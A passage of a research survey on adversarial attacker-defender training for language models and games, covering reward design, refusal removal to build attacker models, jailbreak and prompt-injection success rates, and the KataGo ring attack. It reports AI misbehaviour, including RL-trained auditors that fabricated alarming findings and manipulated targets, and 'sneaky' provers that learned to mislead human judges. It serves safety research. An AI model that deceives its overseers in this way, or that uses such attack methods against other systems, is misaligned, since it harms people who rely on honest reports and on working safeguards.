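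AdvGame's defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's reward were the exact negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which neither complies nor deflects. Paulus and colleagues argue that this would make the attacker's task too easy and that the resulting defender would not be robust.

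AdvGame addresses this by swapping the attacker's rewards for the two kinds of request. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies if the original request is harmful, and when the defender deflects if it is harmless. The table simplifies this to one point for a success and none for a failure. AdvGame's judge actually compares pairs of answers, but the incentives are similar.

| Request | Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker, negated reward | Attacker, swapped reward |
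|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Deflection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker gets the same reward whether the defender produces gibberish or a harmful answer. When the rewards are swapped instead, gibberish earns neither player anything, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attacker then has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

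Swapping creates a new loophole, because the attacker could turn a harmless request into a harmful one and be rewarded when the defender rightly deflects it. A separate judge therefore checks whether each attack keeps the original request's meaning. An attack that changes the meaning always loses to one that preserves it, and the defender's preference between answers to such an attack is set at 50–50.

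The argument is plausible, but Paulus and colleagues' main ablations don't include a version with negated rewards, so AdvGame's results don't show how much the swap contributes. The danger also depends on how the judge scores gibberish. Self-RedTeam negates its main rewards exactly, yet gibberish from the defender is not the attacker's best result. Suppose the classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, and the defender gains or loses one point for each of these two labels. After a harmful request, the defender then gets 0 for gibberish and −2 for a harmful answer, so the attacker still scores higher when the answer is harmful. After a harmless request, the defender gets the full 2 points for gibberish. The defender therefore has the incentive to produce gibberish, and the KL penalty and the ordinary conversations in its training work against it.

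### Constraints on a zero-sum game

Because of Self-RedTeam's smaller rewards for format and for preserving the request's intent, the two roles' full totals don't add up to exactly zero. Liu and colleagues answer that the extra terms are best understood as constraints on which policies the players may use, and that the game itself remains zero-sum:

min over π_A in C_A of max over π_D in C_D of E[r]

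Here π_A and π_D are the attacker's and defender's policies, C_A and C_D are the sets of permitted policies, and r is the reward for harm and refusals alone. Nobody can enforce such rules exactly on a neural network, so training uses soft penalties. The attacker minimises E[r] + λ·Reg(π_A) and the defender maximises E[r] − λ·Reg(π_D), where Reg measures how far a policy breaks the rules. As λ grows without limit, this becomes the constrained game, and for a large finite λ the solution is close to that game's equilibrium.

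This reply works for rules about format and meaning, including AdvGame's meaning check, because they restrict the players' moves without changing who wins. It doesn't work for AdvGame's swap, which changes the reward for a permitted move. Accepting the reply also limits the safety theorem to attackers that obey the rules.

In both systems, a KL penalty also discourages each player from drifting away from its own reference model. These penalties don't cancel, so the players' full objectives would not be exact opposites even if their rewards were.

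### The same problem in image generators

The designers of generative adversarial networks met a similar problem in 2014. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator, G, to turn random noise z into images, and a discriminator, D, to estimate the probability that an image is real. In the zero-sum version, the discriminator maximises

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

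where x is a real image, and the generator minimises the same quantity. Early in training the fakes are poor and the discriminator rejects them with confidence, which leaves the generator with almost no gradient to learn from.

For example, the discriminator might give a fake a probability of 0.01. It computes this probability from a raw score a, as D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and the generator learns by pushing a up. The strength of the push depends on the loss:

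| Generator's loss | Size of the gradient with respect to a | Value at D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact negative: log(1 − D) | D | 0.01 |
| Usual substitute: −log D | 1 − D | 0.99 |

The gradients of both losses point in the same direction, but the substitute's gradient is 99 times as large when the generator is losing badly. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the substitute leads to the same fixed point.

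The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the change as flipping the target instead of the sign. The generator uses the same kind of loss as the discriminator, but with its fakes labelled "real". The game is then no longer zero-sum. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) describes the generator as maximising the discriminator's objective after swapping the real and fake data. AdvGame similarly swaps harmful and harmless requests.

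The exact negative was used mainly in the theory. According to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), even the experiments published in 2014 used the substitute for it, so the substitute is better described as the standard version.

### Raising a loss without limit

Negating a language model's training loss causes trouble after the model has already got worse. The loss for a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Machine unlearning researchers try to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. They often do this by raising the loss on that data, a method called gradient ascent.

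The gradient with respect to the correct word's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. This suits ordinary training, because the push is strong while the model is wrong and fades as it gets the word right. When training is reversed to raise the loss, the push grows from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.99 at p = 0.01 and never stops. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that −log p grows without limit as p approaches 0, so the model can always raise the loss further by lowering the correct word's score or raising the scores of other words.

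*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that under plain gradient ascent, the loss exploded within tens of steps on data the model was supposed to retain. The model's score for general usefulness fell to 0.000, and it wrote only noise. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named this failure "catastrophic collapse". In their experiments, they measured forgetting by how closely the model resembled one that had never seen the data, and by that measure even the forgetting improved only briefly before it got worse.

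A model that has never seen a fact is not as wrong about it as possible. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, illustrate this with a question about a book by an invented author. They scored three answers by how likely the original model found them, and by how strongly a classifier linked them to the data to be forgotten:

| Model | Answer | Log-likelihood | Link to the forgotten data |
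|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The correct title | −0.0074 | 0.9998 |
| Retrained without the data | A plausible but wrong title | −0.9984 | 0.0061 |
| Collapsed | One word repeated | −1.5005 | 0.2824 |

The researchers want the retrained model, which scores best when the objective is the weakest link, but the collapsed model scores best when the objective is the lowest likelihood. After gradient ascent, 100% of the answers to questions about the forgotten data were gibberish, compared with 4.08% when Lu and colleagues trained the model to weaken the link and 0% after retraining.

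The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise concludes that gradient ascent does not exactly reverse the original training. To do that, a developer would have to reverse each update at the parameter values where it was made. Gradient ascent instead starts from the finished model and moves in whatever direction now raises the loss.

Negative preference optimization limits the damage by measuring p against its value in the original model, p_ref. Its loss is

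(2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

which can't fall below 0. The constant β controls how soon the push fades. With β = 1, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent at the start, but only 2% as strong once p has fallen to a hundredth of p_ref. This slows the collapse without removing its cause, since the loss still favours unlikely text. In Lu and colleagues' test, 23.58% of this method's answers were gibberish.

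### OpenAI's sign error

A judge's reward usually lies within fixed limits, so negating it doesn't create an objective without bounds. But the KL penalty then matters a great deal, as researchers at OpenAI discovered by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then raised

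R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives the continuation, and ρ is the probability that the reference model gives it. The average of log(π/ρ) is the KL divergence. Without this penalty, the model filled its continuations with repeated words and exclamation marks, even when the reward had the correct sign.

During the project, a bug in a code revision flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this mistake normally leads to gibberish, but the sign of the KL penalty had flipped too, so training optimized the model for negative sentiment "while still regularizing towards natural language".

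The paper doesn't show the arithmetic, but the KL term's sign probably changed twice. Multiplying all of R by −1 gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which turns the KL penalty into a bonus. Flipping the sign of the KL term again gives −r − β log(π/ρ), which restores the penalty.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The people rating continuations had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. With the reward reversed, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage, a result the paper calls "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when the run had finished.

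Ziegler and colleagues suggest borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop the assembly line, so that any labeller could halt a run that was going wrong. This would help only if people were rating the model's output during training, as they did in some of the team's experiments. In that arrangement, honest low ratings would have made things worse, because they would have taught the reward model to recognise offensive text more precisely, and the flipped sign would then have rewarded the language model more reliably for writing it.

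The accident shows that training can make a model somewhat competent at the opposite of the intended goal. This happened because the reward was inverted while the requirement for natural language remained.

### What the reference model favours

Even with the penalty intact, the two signs don't lead to mirror-image models. For a single prompt with possible responses y, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y))

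The best policy has the same form as in Yun and colleagues' formula for attackers. To see why, define

π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues give this form for the optimum, and *FlipGuard* (2024) gives the constant Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J leaves

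J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. For the inverted reward, the same steps give a policy proportional to ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β).

Suppose there are three responses and β = 0.2. The exponential factors are then e⁵ ≈ 148, 1 and e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy, original sign | Best policy, inverted sign |
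|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +1 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 2.4% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.099 | 0.07% | 39.1% |
| Bad | −1 | 0.001 | 0.000005% | 58.5% |

The policy trained on the original reward puts nearly all its probability on the good response, while the policy trained on the inverted reward puts only about 59% on the bad one. The rewards are symmetrical, so the whole difference comes from the reference model, which already produces the good response 90% of the time and the bad one 0.1% of the time. The inverted policy also moves much further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 4.2 compared with 0.1 for the original policy.

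The penalty also affects the defender. With the reward's original sign, the optimal policy still gives the bad response a tiny probability, and lowering that probability further means moving away from the optimum. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that once training with a KL penalty is close to its optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers the average return.

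A developer can offset the reference model's bias by weakening the penalty. In the example, reducing β to about 0.087 would give the bad response a 99.9% probability under the inverted sign. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, which was 10 for the positive-tone task. A divergence of 10 allows a model to write exclusively the kind of text that the reference produces about once in 22,000 attempts (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000). If the faulty run used this setting, its penalty was weak enough to let the model often write text that the reference seldom wrote.

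Developers can also choose a different reference. In their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues started the defender from the standard version of the model and the attacker from a version with its refusals removed, because the standard version refused to write attacks.

If the penalty had become a bonus, few outputs would have scored higher than gibberish. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the continuations were 24 tokens long. A string in which every token had a reference probability of 1 in 50,000 would earn a bonus of about 52 at β = 0.2, while the rewards in the table differ by at most 2.

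### Auditors that manufactured findings

A developer who wants a model to behave as safely as possible might reward an auditor for reporting the most worrying behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026) tried something close to this at Anthropic in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover unwanted behaviour. At first, a judge scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or, for targets whose instructions contained a planted behaviour, with a yes-or-no reward.

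Both rewards failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they hadn't established. The auditor rewarded for concerning findings often pressed its target for a confession, and the one with the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative. A bad target and a bad audit can both produce an alarming report, so a reward based only on how alarming the report is can't distinguish them.

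Paulus and colleagues saw a similar pattern when their judge scored answers separately. The attacker and the defender both seemed to earn higher validation rewards, but the defender did worse on safety and usefulness benchmarks. Different judges produced the two sets of validation rewards, so the apparent gain means little. Paulus and colleagues take the benchmark results as a sign that separate scores are easier to exploit, though they don't claim this always holds.

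Rosu and Wang then had the judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This was more robust, but they also needed targets with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. An auditor that always raises the alarm does badly on these clean targets, so they play much the same role as harmless requests in a defender's training. Clean targets made up half of each training batch in the best version.

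That auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. The auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about level with Opus 4.6's 13.1, although the training didn't reward realism separately. It also mostly stopped pushing the target to confess and instead ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and its wording to see how the target's answers changed.

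## Does skill learned for one goal carry over to the opposite goal?

Much of the skill carries over, but often not enough to achieve the opposite goal without more training. What the Hex network had learned about the board helped it learn Misère Hex, but what it had learned about choosing moves did not. Experiments in drug design, mathematics and red teaming show a similar split.

### A drug-design score with one sign reversed

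Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, has a program that invents molecules and scores them using predictive models. The score normally rises with a molecule's predicted activity against a disease target and falls with its predicted toxicity. A Swiss government institute that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how such software could be misused. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the company's researchers had never considered the question. To answer it, they changed the score so that it rose with predicted toxicity, and ran the program again.

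In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and many of the new ones were predicted to be more toxic than those. Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, said that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before", according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

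Only one part of the score changed sign. In simplified form:

normal score = activity − toxicity

altered score = activity + toxicity

With the altered score, the program still had to find plausible molecules that do something in the body, so nearly everything it had learned remained useful, including the toxicity predictions normally used to rule molecules out. Like the reward-independent representations used in reinforcement learning, these predictions describe what will happen regardless of whether anyone wants it. Multiplying the whole normal score by −1 would instead have given toxicity − activity, and the program would have avoided molecules that act on the target. The two goals were also unusually close, because the company had already used the program to look for medicines with the same biological target as one of the weapons.

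*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, cites this case as evidence that generative methods are "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise". The case supports that claim about the search and the predictions, but it is weaker evidence about the molecules themselves, because the researchers did not synthesise or test any of them. Searching for high scores also tends to find molecules for which the prediction is wrong. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the score partly tracks real toxicity, but nobody knows how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted.

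The researchers stopped there, without narrowing down the list. In 2022 they published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that left out details of the method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. They also briefed the White House science office and proposed restricting access to such software, for example with waiting lists. Ekins has since asked whether they should have done the work at all.

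Outside experts disagreed about the danger. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes often failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory, and that regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

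### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained one language model, the prover, toward two opposed goals in school mathematics. When told to be "helpful", the prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince a second model, the verifier, and when told to be "sneaky", it earns reward for wrong solutions that do so. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones and is much smaller than the prover, about a thousandth of its size in the main example.

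Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role. The reward is

R = c · h · V if V is above 0, and −1 otherwise

where c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky one. For example:

| Solution | V | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
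|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct or wrong | Below 0 | −1 | −1 |

Changing a prover's role reverses whether it is rewarded or penalized for being correct, but it has to be convincing in either role. As in the drug-design case, only part of the objective reverses.

In each round of training, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included those from earlier provers, then trained a new copy of the prover against it. The helpful prover solved more problems as the rounds went on, and its solutions stayed readable. The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound, with a subtle error such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. Writing a solution like that probably requires most of the knowledge needed to write a correct one.

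The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The sneaky prover had therefore learned something about deceiving people, even though it had practised only on a small model. This result is less certain than the helpful prover's, because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws and the judges still caught a fairly large share of the wrong solutions.

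Mathematical skill alone did not make the solutions convincing. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. When the researchers tried a reward that put the assigned role first and convincingness second, the sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to become convincing.

In the experiment, both roles began every round from the same model, which had already trained on written mathematics. The results show that this earlier knowledge was useful for both goals, but they don't directly test whether helpful training gives a sneaky prover a head start. A direct test would retrain a finished helpful prover to be sneaky and compare it with a sneaky prover trained from the original model.

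Learning both roles together may also have hurt the helpful prover. Its accuracy fell toward the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest this could be because it shared weights with the sneaky one.

### Are more capable models better attackers?

If ordinary training also teaches a model to attack, more capable models should be better attackers even without practice. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the refusals of 22 models so the models would agree to attack, and used 29 models as targets. The attackers followed four published methods and had up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

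An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two rankings matched perfectly, was above 0.84 (the paper's introduction gives a figure above 0.88). More capable models were also harder to attack, so success depended on the gap between the two models. The researchers modelled it as

logit(success rate) = 1.73 · [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

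where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The two constants are medians across targets, leaving out a few early Llama models that were unusually hard to attack. The formula gives these predictions for some invented scores:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

Attack success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, and less strongly with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, but acknowledge that this is speculative. The idea is hard to test with these data because capable models do better on nearly every part of the exam.

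The study is good evidence that general training builds attack skill, although people supplied some of that skill by writing the attack methods, including instructions and examples. It is weaker evidence on whether training a model to resist attacks also makes it better at attacking. More capable models were better at both, but general capability could explain this without either skill helping the other.

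A study from November 2026 found a similar pattern in newer models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested prompt injection at Google DeepMind. Each attacker consisted of 16 copies of one general-purpose model, which shared notes and results. Their aim was to make a target take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as logging a health reading for a user who had asked to book a tutor. The table shows how often the targets resisted the first 150 attempts, so lower figures mean a stronger attacker:

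| Attacker | Average resistance of seven targets | Resistance of Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 42.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 42.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.1% | 87% |

Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the hardest target. When it attacked itself with up to 320 attempts, its resistance fell to 66%.

Other research suggests that size alone does not make a good attacker. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight attackers in a test of faithfulness. The small model Phi-3.5-mini did best, succeeding 10.3% and 13.0% of the time against two Llama targets, while the far larger Qwen2-72B succeeded 6.7% and 7.3% of the time. This suggests that the trend may not hold for every kind of attack, but it doesn't refute the trend, because these models are older and the task is different.

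### Models that refuse to attack

A capable model may also refuse to attack at all. The safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B refused in both AdvGame and MAGIC. Paulus and colleagues therefore used a version with its refusals removed for AdvGame, and Wen and colleagues first had the model imitate example attacks for MAGIC. AdvGame's Qwen attacker needed no such change, so the problem depends on the particular model's training.

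A model may fail to attack because it has the skill but is disposed not to use it, or because it lacks the skill and needs attack data to acquire it. MAGIC's preliminary stage can't show which is true, because examples of attacks could change both the model's disposition and its skill.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, provide a better test. At Microsoft, they compared models that had only had their refusals removed with models that they trained to attack. The target was GPT-4.1, and the attackers could send either a single message or up to five in a conversation. These are the success rates on HarmBench:

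| Attacker | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, standard version | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is "necessary but insufficient" for training an attacker. The table supports "insufficient", since both models without refusals did much worse than the trained attacker. But "necessary" is too strong for Qwen2.5-14B, whose standard version attacked slightly better than the version without refusals. The standard version evidently complied with requests to attack but needed training to do it well.

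Disposition was an obstacle for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that reasons before answering. Its single-message attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time before training and 71.0% afterwards. The researchers observed that such models often recognise the task as adversarial and hold back. Training overcame this reluctance within about ten steps, and the model then quickly learned to attack well. Each explanation is therefore right for some models, and both can apply to the same model.

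Greater general ability did not always make up for missing attack skill. A version of GPT-4o retrained to comply with harmful requests succeeded in only 11.5% of conversations, slightly less often than the much smaller Llama model. When it followed a ready-made attack strategy, its success rate rose to 35.5%. This fits poorly with the trend Panfilov and colleagues found, although different ways of removing refusals may affect a model's abilities differently.

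Habits from ordinary training can also interfere with learning to attack. During training for conversations, attackers often started answering the harmful request themselves instead of writing a message to get the target to answer it. A compliant assistant would do this, but it is useless for an attack. The researchers had to set part of the reward to zero whenever they detected this behavior.

### Which knowledge carries over

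General knowledge of language and of the subject carries over most easily. A sneaky prover needs to know what a correct solution looks like, and an attacker has to write prompts that the target will understand. Planning seems to carry over too. *SIRAJ* (2025) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on and off, and found that it was better at attacking AI agents with reasoning on.

An attacker may also benefit from being similar to its target. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

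Knowledge of which attacks work is harder to get from general training. Kurakin and colleagues tested how much it helps by giving attackers different access to a collection of attack strategies. The target was always Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the figures again show how often it resisted:

| Attacker | No strategies | Fixed collection from earlier attacks | Empty collection, updated after each new success |
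|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

The fixed collection helped the weaker attacker considerably but barely helped the stronger one, apparently because the stronger one could work out similar strategies for itself. Both did best when they could build on their own successes against this target. General capability can replace some attack knowledge, but even a very capable attacker gains a lot from learning what works on its opponent. GPT-Red's advantage over a prompted GPT-5.5 also suggests that specific training still helps strong models.

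The skills an attacker learns against one target often work against others. The Qwen2.5-14B attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to attack GPT-4.1 in conversations also succeeded between 82.0% and 92.5% of the time against three models it had not trained against. However, it had come to rely on a narrow set of approaches, so the high rates partly reflect weaknesses that all these models share.

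Imitating attacks can also be a starting point for finding new ones. In MAGIC, the attacker first learned to imitate example attacks. Reinforcement learning then led it to combine strategies in ways that Wen and colleagues had not seen before. They add that what it discovers depends heavily on those examples and on the model's capacity. The attacker could apply its general skills to attacking, but it needed example attacks to learn from first.

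## Is the opposite goal as cheap to reach?

An attacker and a defender of equal skill may need very different amounts of training and computing, because the attacker needs only one attempt to work while the defender has to withstand all of them.

### One failure is enough

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

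P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If each attempt independently has a 0.0005 probability of success, an attacker needs ln 0.5 / ln 0.9995 ≈ 1,386 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and about 5,990 for a 95% chance. To have an even chance of withstanding a million attempts, a defender would need a failure rate of about one in 1.4 million, over 700 times lower than GPT-5.6's.

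These figures are only illustrative, because the 0.05% is Wallace and colleagues' average over many attempts in different environments. The average would be the same if GPT-5.6 always failed in one environment out of 2,000 and never in the rest. An attacker confined to one of the other environments would then never succeed, however many times it tried.

Learning improves the attacker's odds. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that researchers call an attacker "adaptive" if it knows how the defence works or if it refines its attack by interacting with the target repeatedly. Knowing the defence can raise the chance of success on the first attempt. Refinement raises it from one attempt to the next, so p is no longer constant. For example, if p started at 0.05% and doubled after every 100 attempts, the attacker would need about 386 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 1,386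 if p stayed the same.

Wallace and colleagues measured the benefit of feedback by comparing an attacker model that made independent attempts with the same model when it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both had the same number of queries. With feedback, the attacker broke the defender's instructions in more cases, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The attacker's weights stayed fixed, so it learned only from what it had seen during the attack.

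GPT-Red also learned to find a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities. Finding a four-digit PIN takes about 5,000 blind guesses on average, but at most 14 questions if each one halves the possibilities.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to the finished program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

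The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, usually before KataGo detects the danger. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo running 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% when KataGo ran ten million. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

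The same adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, so its strength can't be general skill at Go. It achieved the inverse of KataGo's goal by learning which mistakes one opponent makes. The 14% is therefore the compute needed to beat one fixed program, and is little guide to the compute needed to train a second program as strong as KataGo.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness, although the adversary transfers poorly to them. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. People can exploit the weakness more flexibly than the adversary can. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Most of the effort goes into finding the weakness, since exploiting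 it afterwards takes almost no computing.

### Attempts to build a resistant program

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. One of the resulting networks won all 50 test games against the old adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring attack to win 47% of games against that network at 4,096 simulations per move.

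Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the type of network was to blame. They then trained an adversary against each finished program. These are the results when the defended program used 65,536 simulations per move:

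| Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Self-play from selected attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used some form of the ring attack. People can easily learn to counter its variations, but the defended programs did not generalise from one to the next.

The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the nine-round program, beat that program in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but in only 4% at 4,096.

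KataGo could defend itself much more easily against an adversary that had stopped learning. In each of the nine rounds, the new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 simulations per move. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training these defences, not counting KataGo's original training.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds weaknesses in other self-play agents by having an adversary remove some of their available moves in small poker games and several other games. The agents did not recover with further training. This is weaker evidence than the Go results about how hard an opposite goal is to reach, because the Go adversary could only make ordinary moves, placing stones or passing.

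### Who gains more from extra computing?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared the returns to attack and defence using language models trained as classifiers, for example to detect spam. The attacks added a string of tokens to the text to make the classifier change its answer. The defence was adversarial training on such examples. For each model size, the researchers estimated how much attack computing, A, would keep the success rate at 2% as the defence computing, D, increased. The relationship is roughly

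A ∝ Dˢ

If s = 1, the success rate stays the same when both sides double their computing. In the experiments, s was below 1 at every size studied, so the attacker gained more from each doubling. If s were 0.5, a made-up value, and the defender doubled its computing, the attacker would need only about 41% more to keep the same success rate.

However, s compares rates of growth, not total compute. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each example succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender did this training once, using about as much compute as attacking ten examples, and the protection applied to every later example.

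The attacker's advantage also shrank as models grew. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, although each example took more compute to process. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if this trend continues. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack, and some larger spam classifiers were easier to attack than smaller ones.

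Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed these data to find how much compute it takes to reduce attack success to 10% or less. On the spam task, the compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much compute for defence and ten times as much for pretraining. Defence compute was equal to about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

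This is encouraging for defenders, but the attack always ran for the same number of steps, so the result doesn't show what happens when attackers also use more compute. The smaller models also went through more rounds of training, which may have inflated the compute they needed and made the growth with model size look slower than it is.

For chat models, the benefit of size depends heavily on the kind of attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the average computing needed to get harmful answers to half of HarmBench's requests. The figures are in trillions of arithmetic operations:

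| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the target's gradients | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| Prompts revised by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
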